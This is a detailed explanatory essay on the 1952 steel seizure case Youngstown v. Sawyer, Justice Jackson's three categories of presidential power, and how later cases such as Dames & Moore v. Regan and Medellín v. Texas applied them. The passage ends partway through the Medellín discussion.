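# Youngstown v. Sawyer and Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power

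## The 1952 steel seizure and what the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is a leading American decision on how far a president may act without Congress. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The companies sued, and the Court held by six votes to three that Truman had no power to do this. Much of the case's later fame comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had authorized them, said nothing about them, or opposed them.

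Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the President, makes him commander in chief of the army and navy, and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." Article II has no general clause on emergencies. When the Supreme Court decides a case, one of its nine justices usually writes an opinion of the Court, which a majority joins and which states the binding ruling. A justice who agrees with the result but has further or different reasons can write a concurrence, and one who disagrees can write a dissent. The steel case produced seven opinions.

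### From a wage dispute to a seizure

The steel companies' contract with the United Steelworkers ran out on December 31, 1951. The union wanted higher wages, and on December 18 it gave notice that it would strike when the contract ended. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute. On December 22 Truman sent it to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend, but not impose, terms in line with the government's anti-inflation rules. The union put off its strike while the Board considered the dispute.

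On March 20, 1952, the Board recommended raises averaging 13¼ cents an hour for that year, with some improvements in holidays and Sunday pay. The union accepted. The companies would not settle unless the government let them raise prices, by $12 a ton in Truman's account, when the price-control law entitled them to about $3. He put their existing profit at $19.50 a ton and the cost of the Board's terms at $4 or $5. (These are one side's numbers, from a broadcast that the Truman Library (1952) has in full.)

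The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Truman invoked "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as President and commander in chief, but the order named no particular statute. Little changed day to day. Sawyer told each company's president to stay on as manager for the government, and the companies could still pay dividends. But the order let Sawyer set the terms of employment, which were the subject of the dispute.

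Truman reported to Congress the next morning. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and said he did not think immediate legislation was essential, though Congress might prefer another course. He wrote again on April 21 because senators were proposing to restrict the money for running the mills. Truman (1952) called much of that debate "extreme and misleading" but repeated that he had "no wish to prevent action by the Congress." Congress passed no legislation approving or rejecting the seizure.

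### The statutes Truman left alone

Three statutes were relevant to the crisis. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over Truman's veto, dealt most directly with strikes of this size. It let the President appoint a board of inquiry and, once the board reported, ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, he was to report to Congress with recommendations. Truman objected that a board would need a week or two, with the mills shut in the meantime, and that the union had already voluntarily waited 99 days. He also thought it unfair to hold the workers at their old wages for another 80 days. The first objection holds only if the process began on April 8. It could have begun earlier, because the Act covered threatened strikes as well as actual ones and this strike had been threatened for months.

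Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the President to seize a plant that failed to fill a government order for defense goods within a set time. The administration did not try to follow this procedure, which it thought slow and uncertain. Section 201 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the President requisition equipment and acquire real property by condemnation, the ordinary legal proceeding for taking property and paying for it. The government's lawyers told the Court that this section was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

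While Congress was working on Taft-Hartley in 1947, the wartime seizure powers had just expired. The House rejected, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the President seize an industry when a stoppage endangered public health or security. In the Senate, Robert Taft explained that Congress could pass an emergency law for a particular strike if necessary. Congress had therefore deliberately left a seizure power out of the Act, though the justices would disagree about how much that mattered.

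### The argument before Judge Pine

The companies went to the federal district court in Washington at once. One judge refused them an immediate restraining order, and Judge David Pine then heard the case in late April. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge maintained that the only limits on the President's emergency power were the ballot box and impeachment. He could have made the much narrower argument that the seizure was a short-term measure in an unusual emergency. Pine asked what would happen if the President told Sawyer to take Baldridge into custody and have him executed in the morning. Baldridge answered that he would have a remedy if there were statutes protecting him, but he could not recall such a statute at the moment.

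The administration's case also went badly outside the courtroom. Devins and Fisher (2002), in *The Steel Seizure Case*, describe a hostile press and an opening defense built on a theory of "unlimited presidential power." In the same weeks, someone at a news conference asked Truman whether his inherent powers (those that come with the office and need no statute or specific clause) would also let him seize newspapers and radio stations. Truman eventually acknowledged in a statement, in very general terms, that the Constitution limited his power.

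Pine (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, found that neither Article II nor any statute authorized the seizure. The government had pointed to seizures by earlier presidents, but he rejected that argument because illegal acts that nobody challenged do not make the next one legal. He would not assume that Taft-Hartley was inadequate when nobody had tried it, or that Congress would fail to act. He wrote that even a strike "with all its awful results" would injure the public less than judicial acceptance of unlimited executive power.

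His opinion is dated April 29, and on April 30 he issued the injunction, a court order barring Sawyer from holding the mills. The steelworkers walked out within minutes of the ruling. The court of appeals stayed the injunction the same day by a vote of five to four, so the mills remained under government control. On May 3 the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the court of appeals to rule, and barred any wage increase in the meantime. It began hearing argument on May 12 and ruled on June 2. The government's lawyers had toned down their argument by then, but Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* suggests that the breadth of their original argument may have contributed to their loss.

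### Black's argument

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court. He first addressed the government's argument that the justices need not reach the constitutional question because the companies could sue for compensation later. Black doubted that the law allowed such a suit for an unlawful taking, and he thought the damage to a going business would be too hard to measure.

1. Any power to issue the order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.
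2. No act of Congress grants it, expressly or by implication.
3. The commander-in-chief clause does not grant it.
4. The clauses on executive power do not grant it either, because the order makes law, and the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress.
5. So the order is invalid.

The government more or less conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, since it did not rely on one. Justice Black also pointed out that Congress had rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed such seizures. To show that the Constitution gave the president this power, the government cited cases upholding broad powers for commanders in a theater of war. Black replied that taking private property to stop a labor dispute from halting production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

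Black's argument depends mostly on the fourth step. He reasoned that a president takes part in lawmaking by recommending and vetoing bills, and otherwise carries out what Congress enacts. Like a statute, Truman's order gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed that policy as a rule for people to follow, and authorized an official to issue further regulations. Congress could have enacted all of this, but Truman was carrying out his own policy rather than one Congress had set.

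If Congress's power to legislate on a subject stops the President from acting on it first, as this argument implies, then a good deal of accepted practice would also be unconstitutional. Justia gives the example of George Washington, who proclaimed American neutrality in 1793, a year before Congress passed its first neutrality statute. Black addressed past practice only briefly, writing that even if other presidents had seized businesses to settle labor disputes, Congress had not thereby lost its "exclusive constitutional authority" over lawmaking. But that reply assumes that the President had no share in the power, which was the point in dispute.

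### Five votes for the opinion, six for the result

Felix Frankfurter, William O. Douglas, Jackson and Harold Burton joined Black's opinion, giving it a majority of five. Tom Clark agreed only with the result. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. Some summaries wrongly report that there was no majority opinion. The mistake is easy to make because all six justices on the winning side wrote opinions, and Frankfurter said even as he joined Black's that the principles seemed to him "more complicated and flexible" than it might suggest. Justia doubts that Black's opinion lays down a constitutional rule at all, because four of the six (Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark) gave more weight to Congress's refusal to grant the seizure power than to the legislative nature of the order.

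Frankfurter wanted to decide as little as possible. He declined to say what Truman could have done if Congress had never legislated on seizure, or if the seizure had been brief and set to end unless Congress approved it. But Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits, and he thought it had withheld the power in 1947 as clearly as if it had written the prohibition into the Taft-Hartley Act.

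Frankfurter was much more receptive to the remaining argument, the one from history, than Pine or Black. He accepted that practice can give meaning to the Constitution's words, an idea known as historical gloss. In his view, courts may treat a presidential practice as "a gloss on 'executive Power'" if it has been systematic and unbroken, Congress has long known of it, and nobody has questioned it before. His model was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.*, a 1915 decision that upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from sale although Congress had opened it to buyers. Presidents had done the same 252 times over 80 years.

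Frankfurter then counted earlier presidential seizures. Abraham Lincoln had taken railroads in territory where fighting had already held up troops, and Congress ratified his order. Woodrow Wilson made eleven industrial seizures, but he acted, or at least purported to act, under statutes, so those seizures didn't show what a president could do without one. Franklin Roosevelt made twelve before Congress passed a new seizure law in June 1943. Existing law covered three of them, and six more came after Congress declared war in December 1941. The remaining three all took place in the second half of 1941. Frankfurter thought three isolated cases were far too few, and he found no long history of Congress knowingly tolerating such seizures that could give them weight.

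The number of precedents depends on whether Korea counts as a war. Frankfurter could set aside the six wartime seizures because Congress had not declared war over Korea and the government's lawyer disclaimed reliance on the powers that come with a declared war. Someone who regarded Korea as a war in every way that mattered would count nine precedents instead of three. Even so, nine seizures within two years are a thin record compared with the land withdrawals in *Midwest Oil*.

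Douglas argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure, or ratify one afterwards, because a seizure is a taking of property, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes, and only Congress can raise the funds.

Burton relied on the procedures Congress had set for this kind of emergency, which did not include seizure and reserved that decision to Congress. He left open the question of what a president could do in response to an invasion or an imminent attack.

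Clark, who had been Truman's attorney general, believed that the Constitution gives the President extensive power in a grave national emergency, but that where Congress has prescribed a way of meeting the crisis, the President must follow it. He drew this limit from *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 decision against a naval seizure that a president had ordered. Congress had authorized the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports, and this ship was sailing from one.

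Vinson, in dissent, thought that Truman was executing the laws. Congress had enacted a huge military procurement program and another program to hold down prices. In Vinson's view, a steel shutdown would have wrecked the first, and the price increase needed to avoid a shutdown would have wrecked the second. Truman had preserved both until Congress could act, told Congress the next morning what he had done, and promised to abide by its decision, and no statute forbade the seizure. Vinson argued that history had long supported presidential initiative, and he quoted Jackson, who as Roosevelt's attorney general had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. He complained that the majority had reduced the President to a "messenger-boy" who could only send Congress a recommendation while disaster arrived. The dissent is strongest on the facts, because the companies had offered nothing to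 rebut the sworn statements about the need for steel. It is weaker on the 1947 vote, in which Congress declined to grant the seizure power. Vinson treated the absence of a prohibition as leaving the President free to act, and he hardly addressed why Congress had rejected the power.

Truman ordered Sawyer to return the mills within minutes of the ruling, and Sawyer did so immediately. The steelworkers went on strike again. On June 10, Truman addressed a joint session of Congress about the dispute (Truman Library, 1952). The strike lasted more than 50 days, until he threatened to seize the mills under the Selective Service Act, the procedure his administration had rejected in April as too slow.

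## Jackson's three categories and how they work

Jackson joined Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, but his concurrence reached the same result by different reasoning. Black based his argument on the seizure being lawmaking, while Jackson gave more weight to what Congress had already done about the subject. Presidential powers, Jackson wrote, "are not fixed but fluctuate", depending on whether they align or conflict with those of Congress. The same act by the same president can therefore be lawful one year and unlawful the next if Congress passes a statute in between.

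Jackson thought a century and a half of debate over presidential power had supplied quotations for each side that mostly cancelled out. He set Alexander Hamilton against James Madison and Theodore Roosevelt against William Howard Taft, and added that Taft even contradicted himself, since as president he had ordered the oil-land withdrawal in the *Midwest Oil* case, but as a professor he wrote a book arguing for a narrower presidency. Jackson also found earlier court decisions of little help, because judges had settled the largest questions on the narrowest grounds. He therefore grouped practical situations in a way he called "somewhat over-simplified", and said he was distinguishing their legal consequences only roughly.

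### The judge who had been attorney general

Jackson had advised Franklin Roosevelt as attorney general before joining the Court in July 1941, and he wrote that this experience probably influenced him more than the conventional legal sources did. It also put him in an awkward position, because he had defended the seizure that became the government's main precedent. Roosevelt had seized the North American Aviation plant in California on June 9, 1941, and Jackson said at the time that the seizure rested on the "aggregate" of the President's powers under the Constitution and the statutes. He argued that because Congress had told the President to equip an army and had paid for the supplies, the President should not let a stoppage cut them off. Vinson's argument for Truman was very similar.

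Jackson replied that the facts were different. According to his note in the decision, North American had binding contracts to supply defense goods, and a 1940 statute let the President seize plants that refused government orders. The owners had practically consented. The strikers were breaking their own union agreement, national labor leaders approved of the seizure, and pickets were keeping workers away from machinery that the government owned. Jackson described the strike as Communist-led and something like an insurrection. The steel dispute, by contrast, was a lawful disagreement over pay, and the government had no property in the mills to protect.

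The 1940 statute is the most important of these differences, because it made the earlier seizure consistent with what Congress wanted. But Jackson admitted that the company could have objected to the seizure on technical grounds, and his 1941 defense had relied on much more than that statute. He seems to have expected these differences would not persuade everyone. Even if the 1941 seizure were a precedent, he wrote, he would not let "earlier partisan advocacy" bind his judgment.

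Jackson's concurrence also simplifies the legal basis for Roosevelt's 1940 trade of old destroyers to Britain for the use of bases. It presents Roosevelt as relying on a statute and making no claim as commander in chief. Fisher, in *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*, examined the legal opinion that Jackson wrote for Roosevelt at the time. The statute was enough to support the deal, but Jackson had also discussed the President's military and foreign-affairs powers, and said only that he need not rest on the military power alone.

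Jackson developed the three categories quickly. White, in *Justice Jackson's draft opinions in The Steel Seizure Cases*, found a short version dated May 8, 1952, four days before the Court heard argument. He suggests that Jackson drew on a 1921 opinion by Judge Augustus Hand about whether a president could stop a company from landing a telegraph cable. Presidents had controlled cable landings since Ulysses Grant's time, and Hand was willing to treat Congress's long tolerance of this as a kind of permission. But he thought the President had to give way where Congress had passed a law freeing a cable from that control.

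The resemblance is strong, and Jackson's papers include a handwritten note on the case. But the note is undated, and the steel company's brief, which cited Hand's opinion, arrived two days after the May 8 draft. Hand may have given Jackson the idea or only confirmed it.

### The three situations

Jackson described the President's power in each situation almost as a sum. When Congress authorizes his action, the President has the powers the Constitution gives him directly, plus whatever part of its own power over the subject Congress can delegate. When Congress is silent, he has only his own powers. When he acts against Congress's will, he has his own powers minus those of Congress over the subject.

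A presidential act belongs in category one when Congress has authorized it, expressly or by implication. Jackson wrote that the President's authority is then "at its maximum." Courts should give the act "the strongest of presumptions" and "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation," and anyone attacking it carries a heavy burden of persuasion. If the President still loses, it usually means that "the Federal Government as an undivided whole lacks power," so a new statute would not help.

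The word "usually" allows for at least one exception. Congress might have a power but be unable to delegate it to the President without limits, a restriction called the non-delegation doctrine. Gerard Magliocca, on the law blog Balkinization (2021), argues that Jackson meant category one to be subject to this restriction. He relies on the concurrence's second footnote and on a brief that Jackson wrote as solicitor general in 1939. The footnote discusses *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, a 1936 decision about an arms embargo that presidents' lawyers often quoted for its sweeping language on foreign affairs. Jackson pointed out that Roosevelt had been acting under a statute in that case. The dispute was about how loosely Congress could delegate, and the Court allowed looser delegation in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

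A president also has to show that Congress authorized the act before he can claim the benefits of category one. When the Court heard argument in November 2025 over President Donald Trump's tariffs, the solicitor general claimed "the strongest presumption of validity" for them, as the Fed Circuit Blog (2025) reported. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president control foreign-linked property and transactions in a declared emergency. The Supreme Court (2026) held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Since the government had conceded that a president has no peacetime tariff power of his own, the tariffs had no legal basis in the case. Jackson's wording leaves some room for dispute, because "latitude of judicial interpretation" could include reading the statute generously.

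Category two covers acts that Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden. The President can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which it is unclear who has it. Jackson thought that Congress's inertia or indifference could sometimes, "at least as a practical matter", enable the President to act. He set no presumption for either side. The outcome would probably depend on "the imperatives of events and contemporary imponderables" more than on theory. His example was Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge review his detention. The Constitution implies that the government may suspend it in some circumstances but does not say which branch decides. Lincoln went ahead despite judicial challenge, and Congress ratified his action in 1863. Jackson did not say what happens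 when a president loses in category two, but presumably Congress could still grant the authority by statute.

In category three the President acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, and his power is "at its lowest ebb." He can win only if a court finds that Congress has no power to act on the subject and that the President's power is therefore exclusive. Jackson called such a power "conclusive and preclusive" and told courts to examine claims to it with caution. Caution makes sense because a win in category three puts the matter beyond Congress's reach, whereas Congress may still regulate a power that the President successfully claims in category two.

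Presidents can win even in Jackson's third category, where they act against the will of Congress. In a footnote, Jackson contrasts two decisions about firing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld the President's power to remove a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required that consent. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it held that Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission against the policy of Congress.

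Subtracting Congress's powers from the President's also explains why congressional silence matters so much. Some powers belong only to the President (pardons are the standard example), some belong only to Congress, and the two share others. A president who uses a shared power while Congress is silent may well succeed. Once Congress passes a law to the contrary, he can rely only on powers that are exclusively his.

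### Sorting the steel seizure

The government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, so it did not fall into category one. For Jackson, this also meant that much of the government's case law did not apply, since precedents like *Curtiss-Wright* concerned presidents who had acted under statutes.

Jackson ruled out category two because Congress had already legislated on the seizure of private property. He counted three statutory policies inconsistent with Truman's seizure, in the Selective Service Act, the Defense Production Act and the Taft-Hartley Act. Truman had used none of their procedures, and he could not claim that Congress's failure to legislate had forced him to invent his own method.

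Vinson replied that Congress, having allowed seizures in less urgent cases, had hardly shown an intention to forbid one on which its whole defense program depended. He also argued that Taft-Hartley was not the only lawful route. The Wage Stabilization Board had authority over labor disputes under the Defense Production Act, and in 1951 the House had defeated attempts to take that authority away. Truman, he reasoned, had therefore chosen one statutory procedure over another.

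This is a good defense of everything Truman did up to April 8, but a weaker defense of the seizure itself, because nothing in the Board's procedure led to taking the mills. Still, the disagreement shows how much depends on how the subject is described. Congress had covered the seizure of private property in detail, but had said very little about what to do when the Board's recommendations fail in the middle of a war.

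That left category three, where the President could win only if the seizure of strike-bound industries was within his domain and beyond Congress's control. Truman had never claimed that. *Article II Executive Branch*, a chapter of the official *Constitution Annotated*, notes that he had conceded that Congress could supersede his order. The concession was politically sensible, and Vinson treated it as proof of good faith. But in Jackson's scheme it nearly conceded the case, because a power that Congress can override is not exclusive.

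### The clauses the government relied on

Jackson examined each source of power the government claimed. In its brief, the government read the clause vesting "the executive Power" in the President as a grant of "all the executive powers of which the Government is capable." Jackson asked why, if that were so, the framers had bothered to list particular powers, including trifling ones such as the power to require written opinions from department heads. He doubted that people who had just rebelled against George III wanted an executive modeled on him. He read the clause as giving the President the powers stated in the rest of Article II.

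The government's argument from the commander-in-chief clause alarmed Jackson more. It claimed that Truman could seize the mills because he had sent troops to Korea on his own authority and the troops needed steel. If that were right, a president could enlarge his control over the country by sending its forces abroad. Jackson concluded that the President is not also "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants." He reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and to provide a navy, which makes supply primarily Congress's responsibility. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment lets the military quarter soldiers in private houses only as the law prescribes.

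Jackson did not want to shrink the President's role as military commander. He would read the President's power to command the armed forces as broadly as possible when they are turned "against the outside world", but not when they are turned inward because of a lawful economic struggle rather than a rebellion. Fisher calls this line between foreign and domestic affairs artificial, since Congress has restricted presidents abroad too, and the Court enforced one such restriction in *Little v. Barreme*. Jackson's own opinion partly supports that criticism, because he acknowledged that Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces might reach "to some unknown extent" into command.

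Jackson dealt with the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" in one short paragraph. He read it together with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. On his reading, the President's authority extends as far as the law does, and the individual has a right that it go no farther. This is the least developed part of the opinion. Vinson had named the laws that Truman was trying to carry out, and in 1941 Jackson had argued that a duty to execute supply laws brings a wide choice of means. The answer to both points has to come from Jackson's earlier argument that Congress had already chosen the means.

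### Emergencies

The remaining claim was that presidents have inherent power to meet an emergency, built up through the practice of earlier administrations. Jackson thought people used words like "inherent", "implied" and "plenary" interchangeably and without fixed meanings. He wrote that the framers had known about emergencies but had provided no special crisis powers apart from the suspension of habeas corpus. He suspected they understood that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies."

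Jackson tested this against three foreign examples. Germany's Weimar constitution let its president suspend individual rights without the legislature's agreement. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights for good. In France, only parliament could grant emergency powers, and it could end them. Britain fought both world wars under something like a temporary dictatorship, but Parliament had created it by statute and could dismiss the ministers who ran it. Jackson admitted that this experience might be inconclusive, but he took it to show that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

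Jackson thought the United States already had a safe way to provide emergency powers. Congress could pass statutes granting powers that the president could use only during a war or a proclaimed emergency, and in 1939 the attorney general had listed 99 such grants. Jackson pointed out that Roosevelt had closed the banks in March 1933 under a 1917 statute, without claiming inherent power.

The later history of that statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act, is less reassuring. By 1977 a House committee complained that presidents had turned the relevant section into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917", and Congress enacted IEEPA that year. In the tariff decision, Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Jackson's line about kindling emergencies against a claim under IEEPA, in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined. The Supreme Court opinion notes that dozens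 of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency that the President wants to keep. So Jackson's warning seems to apply to statutory emergency powers too, at least where Congress cannot easily take them back.

Jackson recognized that a president's party leadership and public standing gave him far more influence than the Constitution's text suggests. He also thought no court ruling could preserve Congress's power if Congress failed to act in time, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

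### Changing the facts

If the government had started condemnation proceedings against the mills under the Defense Production Act, Truman would have had a good claim to category one and its strong presumption. Burton observed in a note to the Supreme Court decision that section 201 of the Act covered the temporary use of facilities, and that the government had started no such proceedings. The companies could still have argued that the Act did not extend to taking over most of an industry, or that a power to condemn buildings did not let Sawyer set wages. Both arguments would have concerned the meaning of a statute, and Congress could have settled them by amending it.

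If Congress had never considered seizure, with no Taft-Hartley Act, no vote in 1947 and no seizure or condemnation statutes, the case would fall into category two and the result would be hard to predict. Vinson and the two justices who joined him would have upheld the order. Clark probably would have too, since he accepted broad emergency power where Congress had prescribed no procedure. That would make four votes to uphold, with Black and Douglas firmly opposed. Frankfurter had declined to decide this question. Jackson's treatment of the clauses suggests that he would have found no independent power to seize a mill, but his description of the twilight zone suggests that a grave enough emergency might have justified the seizure. He never reconciled the two, and the actual facts did not require him to.

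Finally, suppose that Congress had been silent before April 8 and banned the seizure two weeks later. Truman's order would begin in category two and move to category three once the ban became law, which would require his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. He could then no longer rely on Congress's silence and would have to return the mills unless he could show exclusive power over them. Congress could also move a case in the opposite direction by ratifying a president's action, as it did for Lincoln. In the real case, Congress neither banned nor ratified the seizure after receiving Truman's two messages, but its inaction could not help him because the older statutes were still in force.

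### Good policy and individual rights

Jackson's categories don't depend on whether seizing the mills was a good idea. He began his opinion by warning that judges tend to confuse the validity of a power with the cause it serves, and the office with the person who holds it. A seizure that follows a statute belongs in category one even if it is foolish, and one that defies a statute belongs in category three even if it saves the army from running out of shells.

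Congress's approval also does not settle whether an act violates someone's rights. It resolves an objection about which branch may act, but a constitutional right can bar both branches. Fisher's example is the treatment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, which both an executive order and legislation supported. In one of the resulting cases, *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld a curfew. Jackson cited *Hirabayashi* in his footnote on category one as an instance of broad presidential power under a statute. That classification was correct, but the curfew applied to American citizens because of their ancestry, and later generations condemned the wartime measures as unconstitutional.

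## How later cases treated silence, implied refusal and exclusive power

Jackson's categories depend on what Congress wants, but he said little about how a court should work that out when no statute addresses the President's act. He also gave no test for deciding which presidential powers are exclusive. The Supreme Court faced these questions in three foreign-affairs cases between 1981 and 2015.

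### Silence: *Dames & Moore v. Regan*

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency under IEEPA and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. American companies with unpaid bills could still sue Iran, and the Treasury let them obtain attachments, which are court orders holding a defendant's property to pay a later judgment, but it could revoke that permission at any time. Dames & Moore, an American company, sued for about $3.4 million that it said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. It attached the property of several Iranian banks.

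Iran released the hostages on January 20, 1981. In return, the United States had agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran, send the claims to arbitration before a new tribunal, and have American banks transfer Iranian assets by July 19. Carter cancelled the attachments on those assets and ordered the transfers on his last full day in office. In February, Ronald Reagan suspended the claims. Dames & Moore won its case against Iran but could not collect the money, so it sued the government to stop both presidents' orders.

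In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the President's orders cancelling attachments on Iranian assets and suspending claims against Iran in American courts. Justice William Rehnquist wrote the opinion, and all nine justices agreed that the President had the power to issue the orders. Justice Lewis Powell dissented only on compensation, because he wanted to let creditors argue later that the government had taken their property by cancelling their attachments.

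The orders on attachments and transfers were the easier part of the case. IEEPA lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign-owned property and "compel" its transfer. Dames & Moore argued that Congress had meant to let him only freeze or release assets, but Rehnquist saw no reason to ignore the statute's words. He also thought that frozen assets serve as a "bargaining chip" with a hostile country, and that private creditors could reduce that leverage if their attachments bound the President. He put these orders in category one and applied Jackson's strong presumption that they were valid.

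IEEPA did not, however, cover the suspension of claims, because a lawsuit establishes that a defendant owes money and is not in itself a transaction in the defendant's property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which tells a president to use whatever means short of war he thinks necessary to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. Despite the Act's broad wording, Rehnquist was reluctant to find specific authority for the suspension in it, because the Congress of 1868 was worried about countries that refused to recognize naturalized Americans as citizens.

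Rehnquist upheld the suspension anyway. He wrote that both statutes were relevant "in the looser sense" that they showed Congress accepting wide presidential discretion in such crises. He also noted that since at least 1799, presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement, without the Senate's consent. They made at least 80 such agreements between 1817 and 1917, and at least ten more after 1952. In 1949 Congress created a commission to distribute the money from a settlement with Yugoslavia and from future settlements, and it repeatedly amended that statute as new settlements were made. In the 1970s it rejected bills that would have required its approval for executive agreements. Rehnquist quoted Frankfurter on historical gloss and concluded that Congress "may be considered to have consented."

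Rehnquist gave weight to past practice only because Congress had known about it and tolerated it, which lawyers call acquiescence. He also gave weight to the new tribunal, which offered claimants something in exchange, and to the fact that Congress had held hearings on the agreement without passing even a resolution against it. Congress had objected to a settlement before. When an earlier president tried to settle $105 million in claims against Czechoslovakia for $20.5 million, it passed a law requiring a new negotiation.

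Rehnquist did not assign the suspension to one of Jackson's numbered categories. He called the scheme useful but wrote that presidential acts fall along a spectrum from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition, rather than neatly into "three pigeonholes," especially in international crises that Congress could hardly have foreseen in detail. The suspension seems to lie between categories one and two, since no statute authorized it but considerable evidence suggested that Congress approved.

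Rehnquist's spectrum changes how the middle of Jackson's scheme works. Jackson had left the President to rely on his own powers there, but Rehnquist had courts consider all the circumstances that might reveal Congress's views, so evidence of approval could largely substitute for a statute. The spectrum may also make it harder to place an action in category three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the spectrum seems to imply that Congress must restrict a foreign-policy action quite specifically before a court will treat the President as defying it.

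The main objection to this reasoning is that it treats silence as consent. Rehnquist found that neither statute authorized the suspension, then used both as evidence that Congress would accept it. In the steel case, related statutes had counted against Truman. Rehnquist had a fair answer, because Congress refused to grant a seizure power in 1947, while in the 1970s it refused to restrict settlements. But bills fail for many reasons, and a president can veto a restriction that passes, so Congress's failure to restrict him is weaker evidence of approval than a vote to authorize him.

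The evidence of acquiescence is strong for settlements in general but weaker for the suspension of pending lawsuits. Until 1952 the United States treated foreign governments as completely immune from suit, so an early settlement usually gave claimants money they could not have won in court, whereas Dames & Moore had already won its case. Rehnquist relied on the ten settlements after 1952, but he did not say whether any of them had stopped pending lawsuits. The company also pointed to a 1976 statute that opened federal courts to commercial suits against foreign states. Rehnquist replied that the statute removed only the obstacle of immunity and did not limit the President's settlement power.

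In Dames & Moore v. Regan, Rehnquist limited the ruling to settlements that were necessary to resolve a major foreign dispute and that Congress had acquiesced in. The Court also read the case narrowly in its 2026 tariff decision.

### Implied refusal: *Medellín v. Texas*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) began with the 1993 murder of two teenage girls in Houston. José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since preschool, confessed, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The police had not told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, a treaty right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. He raised this only after his first appeal failed, and the Texas courts ruled that he was too late.

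Mexico then sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, or World Court, which hears disputes between countries. In its 2004 *Avena* judgment, the World Court held that the United States had violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed them a review of their convictions and sentences, even if state rules barred late claims. In February 2005, President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying the United States would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision." Texas's highest criminal court held that neither *Avena* nor the memorandum bound it.

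The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for five justices, and John Paul Stevens agreed only with the result. Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

Everyone accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law, but they disputed whether it also bound judges in Texas. A self-executing treaty becomes federal law when the United States ratifies it. A non-self-executing treaty is a promise to other countries that American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a law to carry it out. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with World Court decisions in its cases. Roberts read this as a promise of later action by the political branches. If a country breaks the promise, the Charter's only remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts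 did not think that the President and Senate had meant to give up the option of vetoing enforcement by letting courts enforce the judgments automatically.

The government agreed that the treaties were not self-executing. It argued, however, that a treaty duty to comply with *Avena* implicitly gave the President authority to carry out that duty, which would put the memorandum in category one. Roberts put it in category three, although no statute forbade it:

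1. The Constitution provides two ways to turn a treaty promise into domestic law. Two-thirds of the Senate can consent to a self-executing treaty, or both houses can pass an implementing statute.
2. When the Senate consents to a non-self-executing treaty, it understands that the treaty will have no domestic effect of its own.
3. A president who gives the treaty domestic effect by himself acts against that understanding.
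4. The treaty's non-self-executing character therefore "implicitly prohibits him" from doing so.

The government also argued that Congress had acquiesced. Roberts replied that acquiescence matters in category two, not category three, and that Congress had not acquiesced anyway. After earlier World Court rulings, the executive had refused to comply, changed a federal regulation or written letters to state officials. In 1998 the Secretary of State asked Virginia's governor to delay an execution, and the government told the Supreme Court that it could use "only persuasion" with the state.

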